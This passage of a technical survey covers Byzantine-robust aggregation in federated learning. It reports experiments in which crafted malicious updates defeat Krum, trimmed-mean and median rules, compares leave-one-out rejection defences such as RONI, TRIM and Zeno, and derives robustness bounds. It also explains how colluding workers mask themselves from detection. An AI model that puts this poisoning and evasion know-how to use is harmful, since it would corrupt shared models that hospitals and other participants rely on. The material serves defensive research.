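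These companions lower the selected malicious model's Krum score. With 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each model by adding up the squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. The selected model's 19 companions are almost no distance away, so its score comes almost entirely from 59 honest models, while an honest model's score includes 78 sizeable distances. Krum selected one of the three identical values of −0.1 in Xie and colleagues' example for the same reason.

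A rough calculation shows how much the companions help. Suppose honest values have a standard deviation of σ in each of d parameters, with d large. Two honest models then have a squared distance of about 2dσ², so an honest score is about 78 × 2dσ² = 156dσ². If the malicious model differs from the honest average by kσ in every parameter, its squared distance to an honest model is about (k² + 1)·dσ². Its score is then 59·(k² + 1)·dσ², which is below 156dσ² if k is less than about 1.28. Without companions, k would have to be less than 1. Either way, Krum permits a much larger shift per round than the trimmed mean (0.42σ) or the median (0.3σ).

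Fang and colleagues proved an upper limit on λ for attacks of this form:

λ ≤ √(S / ((m − 2f − 1)·d)) + R/√d.

S is the lowest score of any honest model when the server counts only honest neighbours, and R is the largest distance between an honest local model and w_old. Krum selects w_1′ only if its score is no higher than any honest model's score. The companions add nothing to the score of w_1′, so its squared distances to m − 2f − 1 honest models must sum to at most S. Since w_1′ is √d·λ away from w_old and every honest model is within R of w_old, each of these distances is at least √d·λ − R whenever that number is positive. Substituting this lower bound into the sum and solving for λ gives the limit.

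The first term of the limit depends on how much honest models differ from one another, and the second on how far they move in one round. Under the rough calculation's assumptions, the first term is about 1.6σ with 20 malicious workers out of 100. It rises to 2.5σ with 40 and to 5.8σ with 48, the most Krum tolerates. Late in training, when the honest models differ from w_old mostly by noise, the second term adds about σ. With 20 malicious workers the limit is then about 2.6σ, twice the shift the rough calculation allows. The theorem therefore gives only an upper bound on λ, and the attacker has to search below it for a value that Krum accepts.

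The theorem limits the damage in a single round but not the total over 2,000 rounds, and it doesn't cover malicious models of any other form. The attack could also be stronger than the one in the experiments, since both simplifications rule out solutions that might be better.

### Error rates on four datasets

In the standard experiment, 20 of 100 workers were malicious and attacked in every round. Every worker took part in each round and took one training step before reporting. Fang and colleagues gave the server the exact number of malicious workers to configure Krum and the trimmed mean, an advantage that a real operator seldom has. They repeated each experiment 50 times and reported averages.

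The workers had non-identical data. For MNIST, Fang and colleagues divided the workers into ten groups, one for each digit, and sent each image to the matching group with probability 0.5. About half of the sevens, for example, went to a tenth of the workers.

The table shows the error rates for a small neural network on MNIST, including two simpler attacks for comparison. In the first, malicious workers drew each parameter from a normal distribution fitted to all workers' honest values. In the second, they replaced each label l with 9 − l and then trained honestly.

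| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Label flipping | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Crafted updates, partial knowledge | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Crafted updates, full knowledge | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Guessing randomly among ten digits gives an error rate of 0.90, so Krum's model was nearly useless. The trimmed mean and the median still produced working models, but with error rates two to five times as high as without an attack. Against Krum, an attacker who sees only the data of its own 20 workers can do almost as much damage as one with full knowledge, so keeping the other workers' data secret hardly protects the model.

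Results on three other datasets were similar. Fashion-MNIST has small images of clothing in ten classes. CH-MNIST has 5,000 tissue images in eight classes, taken from patients with colorectal cancer, and Breast Cancer Wisconsin has 569 patient records with 30 measurements each. Each cell below gives the error rate without an attack, under a partial-knowledge attack and under a full-knowledge attack.

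| Dataset and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.14 / 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.13 / 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 0.16 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.21 / 0.29 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | 0.29 / 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Breast Cancer, neural network | 0.03 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.17 / 0.18 |

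Krum was the weakest rule on every dataset except the last, where the three were about equal. Neither the trimmed mean nor the median was consistently better than the other. The attacks did the most harm to these two rules on the tissue images and the least on the patient records. Fang and colleagues suggest that the number of inputs matters, since each image has 4,096 pixels and each patient record has 30 measurements. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including the number of classes and the network used.

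Robust aggregation also raised the error rate when nobody attacked. On the tissue images, the rate was 0.09 with plain averaging, 0.17 with the trimmed mean or the median, and 0.29 with Krum.

These results do not contradict Yin and colleagues' error bounds, which leave out constant factors. Fang and colleagues point out that errors of 1/√n and 100/√n satisfy the same bound, although the second is a hundred times the first.

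### Noise and poisoned data

The random noise had almost no effect on MNIST. It matched the spread of the honest values but had no consistent direction, so it largely cancelled out. It had somewhat more effect on the tissue images, raising the trimmed mean's error rate from 0.17 to 0.25. Label flipping also worked in a few cases, notably on the tissue images, where it raised the same error rate to 0.37.

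Random noise can do much more harm when it is large. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 15 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy across defences was 71.2% without an attack, 50.3% under random noise and 50.5% under the 2020 attack. The noise was centred on zero, did not imitate the honest updates, and could be large enough to disrupt defences that lack a robust statistic such as the median. An attack can greatly lower an average over many defences by defeating the weak ones, so this result doesn't contradict the 2020 finding that mild noise fails against Krum, the trimmed mean and the median.

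The stronger data-poisoning attack described earlier, with its 240 poisoned examples, also did little against the robust rules. Fang and colleagues tested it on 6,000 MNIST images. They first confirmed that the poisoned examples worked when one computer trained on all the data, raising the error rate from 0.10 to 0.16. In federated training, they either gave all the poisoned examples to one malicious worker or spread them over all 20. Neither arrangement raised the error rate under any robust rule by more than 0.02.

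Even when the attacker had only partial knowledge, altered updates raised the error rate from 0.23 to 0.85 for Krum and from 0.12 to 0.27 for the trimmed mean. The median's error rate rose less in this test, from 0.13 to 0.19. The attacker chose the poisoned data without regard to the aggregation rule, and that data reached the server only through honest training on a fifth of the workers.

### Conditions that help the attacker

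The attacks became effective once the malicious share of workers exceeded roughly 10 to 15%, and error rates generally rose as that share grew. Under Krum, however, the error rate sometimes fell when the attacker gained more workers, perhaps because the result depends on which single model Krum selects.

With the share of malicious workers fixed at 20%, the attack on the median did more damage in larger systems, where the attacker had more workers of its own from which to estimate the honest direction. Attacking in more of the rounds also increased the damage. Trimming more values than there were malicious workers reduced the damage but slightly raised the error rate when there was no attack.

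Non-identical data generally helped the attacker too. Fang and colleagues found that error rates rose for the trimmed mean and the median as the workers' data became less alike, but fluctuated for Krum. Their way of dividing the data probably understates the problem, because workers in the same group get the same mixture of labels, so each resembles several others.

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared this division with one in which every worker gets its own random mixture, which they found closer to real federated datasets. When they ran the attack against the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST with the 2020 division, it lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points at the mildest setting and 9 at the most extreme. With individual mixtures, it lowered accuracy by 8 points at the mildest setting and 27 at the most extreme, from 86% to 59%.

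In the 2020 study, the error rate fell when workers trained for more local steps before reporting, both with and without an attack. Fang and colleagues attribute this to local models that are more accurate and differ less from one another. The attack still raised the error rate by more than 30% when workers took ten steps.

Khan and colleagues found a larger benefit. An earlier study that used one step per round had reported that the attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. With several steps per round and carefully chosen settings, Khan and colleagues needed only 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%. They attribute the smaller drop to the shorter training, which gives the attacker fewer rounds to act. The benefit did not carry over to harder tasks, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy with the trimmed mean fell by as much as 50%.

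In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, average accuracy under the 2020 attack was lower when workers had non-identical data and higher when they took several steps per round instead of one. With one step per round, average accuracy was 53.3% with identical data and 29.1% with non-identical data. With several steps, the figures were 64.9% and 54.8%.

### Attacking the wrong rule

Fang and colleagues tested whether keeping the aggregation rule secret gives some protection. They crafted updates against one rule and sent them to a server that used another. The table gives the error rates for logistic regression on MNIST with partial knowledge.

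| Updates crafted against | Server uses Krum | Server uses trimmed mean | Server uses median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Updates crafted against the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. Each of their parameters lies at or beyond the edge of the range of honest clients' values, so the whole model is much too far from the others for Krum to select it. Updates crafted against Krum have to stay closer to the honest clients' models, so they did some harm under all three rules, though much less under the trimmed mean and the median than under Krum. Keeping the rule secret can therefore reduce the damage, but an attacker who doesn't know the rule can craft updates against Krum and expect some effect under any of the three.

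The attack on Krum also worked against Bulyan, which uses Krum in its first stage. The error rate rose from 0.14 to 0.36 when the attacker had partial knowledge and to 0.38 with full knowledge. The test used 20 malicious workers, which is within the number Bulyan's guarantee covers.

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, repeated both attacks on a neural network trained on MNIST, with an attacker who had full knowledge. For both Krum and the trimmed mean, the error rate rose far more under the attack built against that rule than under the other attack. The attack on Krum raised Krum's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90 and the trimmed mean's from 0.06 to 0.08. The attack on the trimmed mean raised the trimmed mean's error rate from 0.06 to 0.27 and left Krum's at 0.10. It also raised the error rate of FoolsGold, a later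 defence that looks for workers with suspiciously similar updates, from 0.09 to 0.37.

### What the operator would see

Baruch and colleagues had expected operators to notice an attack that ruins the model. An operator could, for instance, track the training error and return to an earlier model whenever it suddenly rises. Fang and colleagues report that this would not work, because the training error keeps falling without unusual jumps until the model converges, even when the attacker acts in every round.

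The two-parameter example suggests why. The attack changed the new model from 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.45 and 0.28, but both parameters moved in the right direction from their starting values of 0.40 and 0.30, so the model still improved. An operator would have to know how much it should have improved, but has no unattacked training run for comparison.

A server with test data can do somewhat better by keeping the best global model from the whole run instead of the last one. Fang and colleagues tried this on MNIST with the neural network, and even let the server choose by the same test error they reported. An attacker with partial knowledge still produced error rates of 0.69 for Krum, 0.12 for the trimmed mean and 0.11 for the median. Only the median improved much, from 0.28 with the last model. When the attacker had full knowledge, the median's error rate stayed at 0.32. They also used leave-one-out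 tests to try to identify and reject individual malicious models, with mixed success.

### Small models and many malicious workers

The 2020 experiments used small models and mostly easy datasets, and MNIST is an especially poor guide to other tasks. Larger models have not proved safer. When Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues repeated the attack in 2025 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a much larger image network, it produced error rates of 0.79 for the trimmed mean and 0.84 for the median. The 2025 and 2020 studies share a first author, but Khan and colleagues also found heavy losses on CIFAR-10.

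The assumption that a fifth of all workers are malicious is harder to defend. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022), two of the four researchers behind the 2020 study, called a large share of compromised genuine devices unrealistic in systems with millions of participants, and turned to attackers who register fake devices instead. The 2020 study had already allowed for fake workers. Its results apply most directly to a consortium of a few dozen organisations that all take part in every round. In such a group, two or three malicious members would bring the share close to the 10 to 15% at which the attacks began to work.

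## Rejecting updates by leave-one-out tests, 2018–2020

A server that holds some trusted data can test updates before it aggregates them. Testing against trusted data began as a defence against poisoned training examples. Between 2018 and 2020, some researchers extended it to updates by scoring each one on its own, and others by comparing the global models produced with and without each worker.

### Testing training examples: RONI and TRIM

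In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed how an outsider could ruin SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from labelled messages. The attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate email.

Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it:

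1. The operator draws 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the existing mail.
2. The operator trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the message under test.
3. The operator counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. After five such draws, the operator averages the results and discards the message if it did a lot of harm.

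In a small test, each attack message made the filter recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages caused a drop of more than 4.4. A threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 therefore catches every attack message without a false alarm. The tiny training sets made the attack messages easier to detect, because one message has far more influence among 20 than among 10,000.

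RONI failed when the attacker wanted to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. That attack hardly affects other messages, so the validation set did not reveal it. A federated server that relies on a validation set has the same problem with backdoors.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced TRIM, a defence for linear regression. Suppose an attacker has added p poisoned examples to n clean ones. TRIM looks for the n examples, and the model fitted to them, that give the lowest loss. There are too many subsets to check, so TRIM starts by fitting a model to n random examples. It then selects the n examples that this model fits best from all n + p, refits the model to them, and repeats these two steps until the loss stops changing.

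TRIM can fit a single constant to the seven-worker numbers from earlier, with n = 6. If the first random subset leaves out 1.5, the best constant is −7.52. The value −50 is about 42 away from it and the others are at most about 9 away, so TRIM drops −50. The new constant is 1.07, the average of the honest values.

TRIM has a guarantee that holds for any poisoned data. If p = αn with α below 1, the best solution fits at least (1 − α)n clean examples with a mean squared error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained only on clean data. With α = 0.2, it fits at least 80% of the clean examples with an error at most 25% above that loss. The guarantee does not cover the other 20% of clean examples, and it applies only to the best solution, which TRIM may not find.

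The operator also has to give TRIM an estimate of how many examples are poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that a wrong estimate raises the model's error. If the estimate is too low, TRIM keeps some poisoned examples, and if it is too high, TRIM throws away useful clean ones.

### Zeno: scoring each update on its own

RONI and TRIM both need access to the training examples, which a federated server does not have. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, tested gradients instead. Their server estimates how much the model would improve if it followed one worker's gradient and ignored all the others. For the current model w and a gradient v, the score is

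L_r(w) − L_r(w − γ·v) − ρ·‖v‖².

L_r is the average loss on a few trusted examples, γ is the step size and ρ is a small constant. The difference between the losses measures the improvement, and the last term penalises large gradients, which do more harm if they are false. The server draws the examples after all the gradients have arrived, so a worker can't tailor its gradient to them. The server then discards the b gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

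Zeno needs only one honest worker, provided that b is at least f, the number of Byzantine workers. Krum and the median rely on an honest majority as their reference, whereas Zeno uses the server's own examples. The proof compares the ranking of all gradients with the ranking of the honest ones alone. At each rank, the gradient in the full ranking scores at least as well as the one in the honest ranking. A false gradient can therefore survive only if it scores as well as an honest one.

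The guarantee is weaker than "one honest worker" suggests. Let V be the variance of an honest gradient. After many rounds, Xie and colleagues bound the average squared length of the true gradient by roughly

2V·(b − f + 1)(m − f)/(m − b)².

This amount does not shrink with further training. With 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, and b = 8, it is V/6. If the operator cautiously sets b = 12, it rises to about 1.9V. With 19 Byzantine workers it is 2V, because the server then uses only one gradient per round.

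Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers and only four validation examples per round. When 8 workers trained on swapped labels, Zeno did about as well as Krum. With 12 such workers, it did much better than Krum, the median or plain averaging. In another test, 12 workers sent the same reversed gradient, and only Zeno kept training from diverging.

In these tests the faulty workers did not try to get a good score. The server also knew the entire dataset, even when the workers held different data. Such knowledge is realistic in volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out the data, but not in federated learning.

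### Comparing global models with and without each worker

In 2020, Fang and colleagues adapted RONI and TRIM to local models. Their server has a validation set and knows f. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes the global model w from all m local models, and a model w_−i without each worker i.
2. It measures each worker's leave-one-out impact on the validation set, either in error rate, E(w) − E(w_−i), or in loss, L(w) − L(w_−i).
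3. It removes the f workers with the largest impact and aggregates the remaining local models.

Error-based rejection uses E, and loss-based rejection uses L. A combined version removes every worker that either test would remove. Since w is the same for every worker, the server in effect removes the f workers whose absence gives the lowest error or loss.

Loss-based rejection works more like RONI than TRIM, although Fang and colleagues present it as derived from TRIM. It evaluates workers one at a time, whereas TRIM selects a whole subset of examples.

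The tests of the defences used logistic regression on MNIST, with 20 malicious workers out of 100. The attacker had partial knowledge and crafted its updates against either Krum or the trimmed mean. The table gives the final models' error rates.

| Server's rule | Attack | No rejection | Error-based | Loss-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | none | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Krum | on Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
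| Krum | on trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | none | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | on Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | on trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | none | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Median | on Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | on trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Under the same settings, the undefended error rates differ by up to 0.02 from those in the earlier experiment on attacking the wrong rule, so differences of that size in this table mean little.

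Loss-based rejection completely removed the effect of the attack designed for the trimmed mean, whether the aggregation rule was the trimmed mean or the median. It was much less effective against the attack designed for Krum when Krum was the aggregation rule. Even the combined version left an error rate of 0.48 in that case, more than three times the rate without an attack.

The seven-worker example suggests why loss-based rejection worked for the trimmed mean. With the malicious value 0.6, the trimmed mean is 0.98. Without it, the server trims 0.7 instead and the result rises to 1.05, close to the honest average of 1.07. Leaving out the honest 0.7 also gives 1.05, so the server cannot tell from a single parameter which of the two workers is malicious. But an honest worker with the lowest value for one parameter usually has a middling value for the next, whereas a malicious worker's values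 are extreme for nearly every parameter and usually on the harmful side. Leaving out a malicious worker therefore improves the model much more consistently than leaving out an honest one.

Error-based rejection did worse, probably because the error rate is too coarse a measure. With 100 validation images, it can change only in steps of 0.01. Leaving out one of 100 workers changes the global model slightly, which may not change the predicted label of any image. Many workers then have the same impact, and the server has no good reason to remove one rather than another. The loss also reflects the model's confidence in each label, so it registers much smaller changes.

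Rejecting updates can raise the error rate. Error-based rejection raised the median's error rate from 0.19 to 0.25 under the attack on the trimmed mean. Under the attack on Krum, all three versions raised the error rates of both the trimmed mean and the median. Fang and colleagues explain that this happens because the server sometimes removes honest workers. If all 20 rejected workers are honest, the malicious share rises from 20% to 25%.

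Honest updates may even have looked more harmful than the malicious ones in those tests. Updates crafted against Krum do only moderate harm under the other rules. About half of an honest worker's images showed the same digit, and an update that favours one digit can raise the loss on a balanced validation set.

The good results for loss-based rejection come from favourable conditions. The experiment covers one simple model and one easy dataset. The validation images came from the test set, so they matched the final test perfectly, and the server was given the exact number of malicious workers. The attacker also did not adapt its updates to the rejection step.

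### The leave-one-out change under plain averaging

The leave-one-out formula for plain averaging given earlier takes two steps to derive. Let w̄ be the average of all m local models. The other workers' models add up to m·w̄ − w_i, so the average without worker i is

w̄_−i = (m·w̄ − w_i)/(m − 1).

Subtracting this from w̄ gives

w̄ − w̄_−i = (w_i − w̄)/(m − 1).

With 100 workers, including one worker moves the average by 1/99 of that worker's distance from it. For such a small change, the effect on the validation loss is approximately

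L(w̄) − L(w̄_−i) ≈ ∇L(w̄)·(w_i − w̄)/(m − 1),

where ∇L(w̄) is the gradient of the validation loss at the average. A worker appears harmful if its model differs from the average in a direction that raises this loss.

To compute this approximation, the server needs only one gradient on the validation set and one inner product per worker, and it does not have to build the m leave-one-out models.

The approximation is poor when one worker changes the average a lot. In the earlier ten-worker example, nine workers send 1.0 and one sends −89, so the average is −8. The loss is (w − 1)², and its gradient at −8 is −18. The formula gives the malicious worker an impact of −18 × (−81)/9 = 162, twice the true value of 81. For each honest worker it gives −18, close to the true −19, so the ranking is still correct.

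These approximate impacts always add up to zero (162 − 9 × 18 = 0 here), because the workers' deviations from their own average cancel out. Unless all the impacts are zero, some must be positive, even when every worker is honest, so a positive impact is not evidence of malice. A server that removes the f workers with the largest impact will remove honest workers whenever fewer than f are malicious.

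The formula also connects leave-one-out tests with Zeno when workers send gradients and the steps are small. Both methods then rank a gradient by its inner product with the validation gradient, so their rankings are nearly the same apart from the effect of Zeno's penalty for length. The similarity disappears when the leave-one-out test uses Krum to aggregate the gradients.

### Masking

Under Krum, several malicious workers can evade a leave-one-out test by sending nearly the same update. If the server leaves out one of these updates, Krum selects another, and the global model barely changes.

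Suppose nine workers send gradients and f = 3. The six honest workers send g + e_1, ..., g + e_6, where g is the true gradient and each e_i is one worker's random error. The errors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, which is roughly how independent random errors behave in a model with many parameters. The three malicious workers all send g − 1.2u, where u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to every e_i.

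The squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2 between two honest gradients, 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 between an honest and a malicious one, and 0 between two malicious ones. Krum scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its m − f − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours, and picks the gradient with the lowest score. An honest gradient has four neighbours at 2, so its score is 8. Krum therefore picks a malicious gradient, which has two neighbours at 0 and two at 2.44 and so scores 4.88.

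The table shows what happens when the server leaves workers out and keeps f = 3.

| Workers left out | Neighbours counted | Malicious score | Honest score | Krum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4.88 | 8 | malicious |
| One honest | 3 | 2.44 | 6 | malicious |
| One malicious | 3 | 4.88 | 6 | malicious |
| Two malicious | 2 | 4.88 | 4 | honest |

Krum still returns g − 1.2u whichever single worker the server leaves out, so all nine workers have zero impact on the parameters, the error rate and the loss. With eight workers, f = 3 is just outside Krum's guarantee, but lowering f to 2 does not change the result. A malicious gradient then scores 4.88 if the missing worker is honest and 7.32 if it is malicious. An honest gradient scores 8, and Krum selects the lowest score.

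If the server breaks the ties at random and removes three workers, it has a 23% chance of removing at least two of the malicious ones (19 of the 84 possible groups of three). Otherwise Krum selects a malicious gradient again.

The attack does damage if g points along u and has length 1. The malicious gradient is then −0.2u, which points opposite to g. To a first approximation, with step size α, a step using an honest gradient lowers the loss by α, while one using the malicious gradient raises it by 0.2α. Leaving out two malicious workers together therefore lowers the loss by 1.2α, although leaving out either one alone changes nothing.

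The server could test pairs of workers. There are 36 pairs here, and three of them consist of two malicious workers. Baruch and colleagues' suggestion of blocking groups of workers would work in the same way, but the groups have to be large enough. With 80 honest and 20 malicious workers and the same distances, Krum's choice changes only after the server leaves out seven malicious workers, and there are about 16 billion possible groups of seven.

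Testing random subsets can take less computation than testing every group. Suppose the server sets aside one malicious worker by chance and then runs leave-one-out tests on the remaining eight. Leaving out either of the other two malicious workers now changes Krum's choice, while leaving out an honest worker does not. RONI already tests each message against small random samples. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes RONI as measuring leave-one-out effects on subsets, but notes that it needs many samples and that its inventors did not specify how to choose the subsets.

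Masking depends heavily on the aggregation rule. If the server averages the gradients instead, the loss falls by 0.6α with all nine workers, by 0.7α without one malicious worker and by 0.55α without one honest worker. Each malicious worker has an impact of 0.1α and each honest worker an impact of −0.05α, so the test identifies all three malicious workers. Zeno also separates them from the honest workers, because it tests each gradient alone and identical copies all get the same bad score. A server could therefore use Krum to aggregate and averaging for the leave-one-out test, though Fang and colleagues used the same rule for both.

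Averaging does not prevent masking when the server measures the error rate. If two workers each send values extreme enough to ruin the average, a ten-class model may have an error rate of 0.90 with both updates included and still 0.90 when the server leaves out either one alone.

Masking probably explains much of Krum's poor result in the 2020 experiment, since the attacker placed the other malicious models very close to the one it wanted Krum to select. The masking was incomplete, because rejection still lowered the error rate from 0.72 to between 0.48 and 0.62. The malicious models were not identical, and removing a few of them may have changed Krum's choice in some rounds.

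The same problem affects tests on training data. According to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), poisoned examples that do little harm individually but cause errors together may evade both RONI and a variant that measures each example's effect only on the attacker's target.

### What the tests cost

With 100 workers, leave-one-out tests require 100 extra aggregations per round, and evaluating each resulting model on 100 validation examples takes 10,000 predictions in total. Krum compares 4,950 pairs of local models in a single aggregation with all 100 workers. The 100 tests would require about 485,000 comparisons if the server recomputed the distances each time, but it can avoid this by storing them.

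Zeno needs less computation. With 20 workers and four validation examples, it evaluates the loss 84 times per round. Xie and colleagues compare this with Krum's 190 distance calculations, assuming roughly that evaluating the loss once takes about as long as calculating one distance. They add that the server does less work than a single worker, which processes 100 examples per step.

A trusted validation set is harder to obtain than computing power, and a small one can miss rare classes. A random set of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing no example of a class that makes up 1% of the data. Tests on that set would then detect neither harm to that class nor a worker's contribution to it.

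As with TRIM, the operator must estimate how many workers are malicious, and an estimate that is too high or too low does harm. The combined version can remove up to twice as many workers as the operator specified. RONI uses a threshold instead of a fixed number, but the threshold needs calibration.

The test is especially likely to remove honest workers with rare data. Suppose one hospital has most of the cases of a rare disease, and such cases make up 1% of the validation set. Including its update lowers the loss on those cases by 0.5 but raises it by 0.01 on all the others. The overall loss changes by −0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = +0.0049, so the test classifies the hospital as harmful and may remove it, although the model needs its data to recognise the disease.

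In the 2020 experiment, removing 20 honest workers in every round without an attack left the error rate unchanged. But for each digit, ten workers had similar data, so others could often replace a rejected worker. Fang and colleagues warn that rejection makes the global model slower to learn from new data, because the server may mistake workers with new data for malicious ones.

The theory behind Zeno has the same limitation. When workers have different data, its error bound includes the term 4bG/m, where b is the number of workers whose updates the server discards, m is the total number of workers, and G is an upper limit on the average squared length of an honest gradient. The squared length of the true gradient can't exceed G, so the bound is uninformative once the server discards updates from a quarter or more of the workers.

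## Repairs to aggregation when workers hold different data, 2021–2026

A leave-one-out test can reject an honest hospital because its patients are unusual, and robust aggregation rules have the same weakness. Suppose ten hospitals each send one number for a parameter. Seven have similar patients and send 1.0, while three treat a rarer form of the disease and send −2.0. The server should use the average, 0.1, if all ten are honest, but 1.0 if the last three are malicious. Because the ten numbers are the same in both cases, a rule that uses only the numbers must give the same answer.

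The median is 1.0, and so is the trimmed mean when the server removes three values from each end. With f = 3, the Krum score is 0 for 1.0 and 27 for −2.0, so Krum also returns 1.0. If the three hospitals are honest, the server takes a step ten times too long, and those hospitals' patients have no influence on the model.

### Losing accuracy without an attacker

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi measured this effect on MNIST in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). They first trained with 20 honest workers on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. They then used balanced data and 25 workers, five of them malicious. All five copied the update of one honest worker, so that worker's data counted six times. The table gives the accuracy in percent. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, and centred clipping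 is a newer rule explained below.

| Rule | No attacker, identical data | No attacker, non-identical data | Copying, identical data | Copying, non-identical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

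A few digits made up most of the images in the first experiment, so an accuracy of 80 to 90% means the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. In the second experiment, the malicious workers sent only updates that an honest worker had also sent, yet Krum's accuracy fell by more than half.

Similar errors can occur when all workers draw from the same distribution. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of a skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median 1.26. Adding more workers brings the median of their values closer to 1.26, not to the correct value of 1.5. Unlike the errors caused by non-identical data, this error shrinks with larger batches, because averages over many examples are less skewed.

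### The error that no rule can avoid

To compare rules, researchers needed a measure that takes the differences between honest workers into account. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced the one now in common use. A rule F is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any m updates x_1, ..., x_m and any group S of m − f of them,

‖F(x_1, ..., x_m) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(m − f)) · Σ_(i in S) ‖x_i − x̄_S‖².

Here x̄_S is the group's average, and the expression multiplied by κ is the group's variance. The inequality has to hold for every group because any m − f workers could be the honest ones. So κ limits the error relative to the spread of the honest updates. If κ = 1, the result is no farther from the honest average than a typical honest update is. Plain averaging has no finite κ, since one Byzantine worker can move the average anywhere.

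A rule that satisfies the inequality for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's *robustness coefficient* as the smallest κ for which the inequality holds.

The hospital example shows why this coefficient can't be zero. With f = 3, the seven hospitals that sent 1.0 might be the honest group. Their variance is zero, so any rule with a finite κ must return exactly 1.0. But the honest group might also be the three hospitals that sent −2.0 and four of the others, with three malicious hospitals copying the value 1.0. The honest average is then −0.29 and the variance is 2.20. The squared error of returning 1.0 is 1.65, which is 0.75 times the variance, so κ must be at least 0.75.

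The same argument for m workers gives

κ ≥ f/(m − 2f).

With 100 workers, this minimum is 0.125 for 10 Byzantine workers, 0.33 for 20, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49.

The finished model also has an unavoidable error. Suppose the parameter value that best fits each hospital's patients is either 1.0 or −2.0, and every worker reports consistently with its value in every round. The best model for the honest group is 1.0 in the first case and −0.29 in the second. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any value it chooses is off by at least 0.64 in one of them. If the two groups' values are a distance D apart, this error is f·D/(2(m − f)). It grows with the number of Byzantine workers and with the differences between honest ones, and further training does not reduce it.

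Karimireddy and colleagues describe an exception when one model can fit all the honest workers' data perfectly, as a very large model sometimes can. The honest workers' gradients are all zero at that model, so they do not differ there, and training can reach the exact optimum.

### Krum and MultiKrum compared with the minimum

Bareilles and colleagues derived lower and upper bounds on the coefficients of Krum and of MultiKrum, which averages the updates with the lowest Krum scores. The table shows these bounds for 100 workers, with MultiKrum averaging as many updates as there are honest workers.

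| Byzantine workers | Minimum for any rule | Krum | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.2 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.6 to 7.8 | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 4.5 to 17.5 | 2.0 to 17.3 |

Krum's coefficient stays near or above 1 even when there are few Byzantine workers, because Krum returns a single worker's update. If half the honest workers send 0 and half send 1, Krum returns either 0 or 1, although the average is 0.5. MultiKrum can return a value in between.

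Averaging only a few updates does not lower the upper limit. When Byzantine workers are rare, the limit starts to fall once MultiKrum averages about 17% of the updates. With 40 Byzantine workers out of 100, averaging barely lowers it. MultiKrum also does not help the three hospitals when f = 3, because it averages the seven values of 1.0.

### Worker momentum against repeated small shifts

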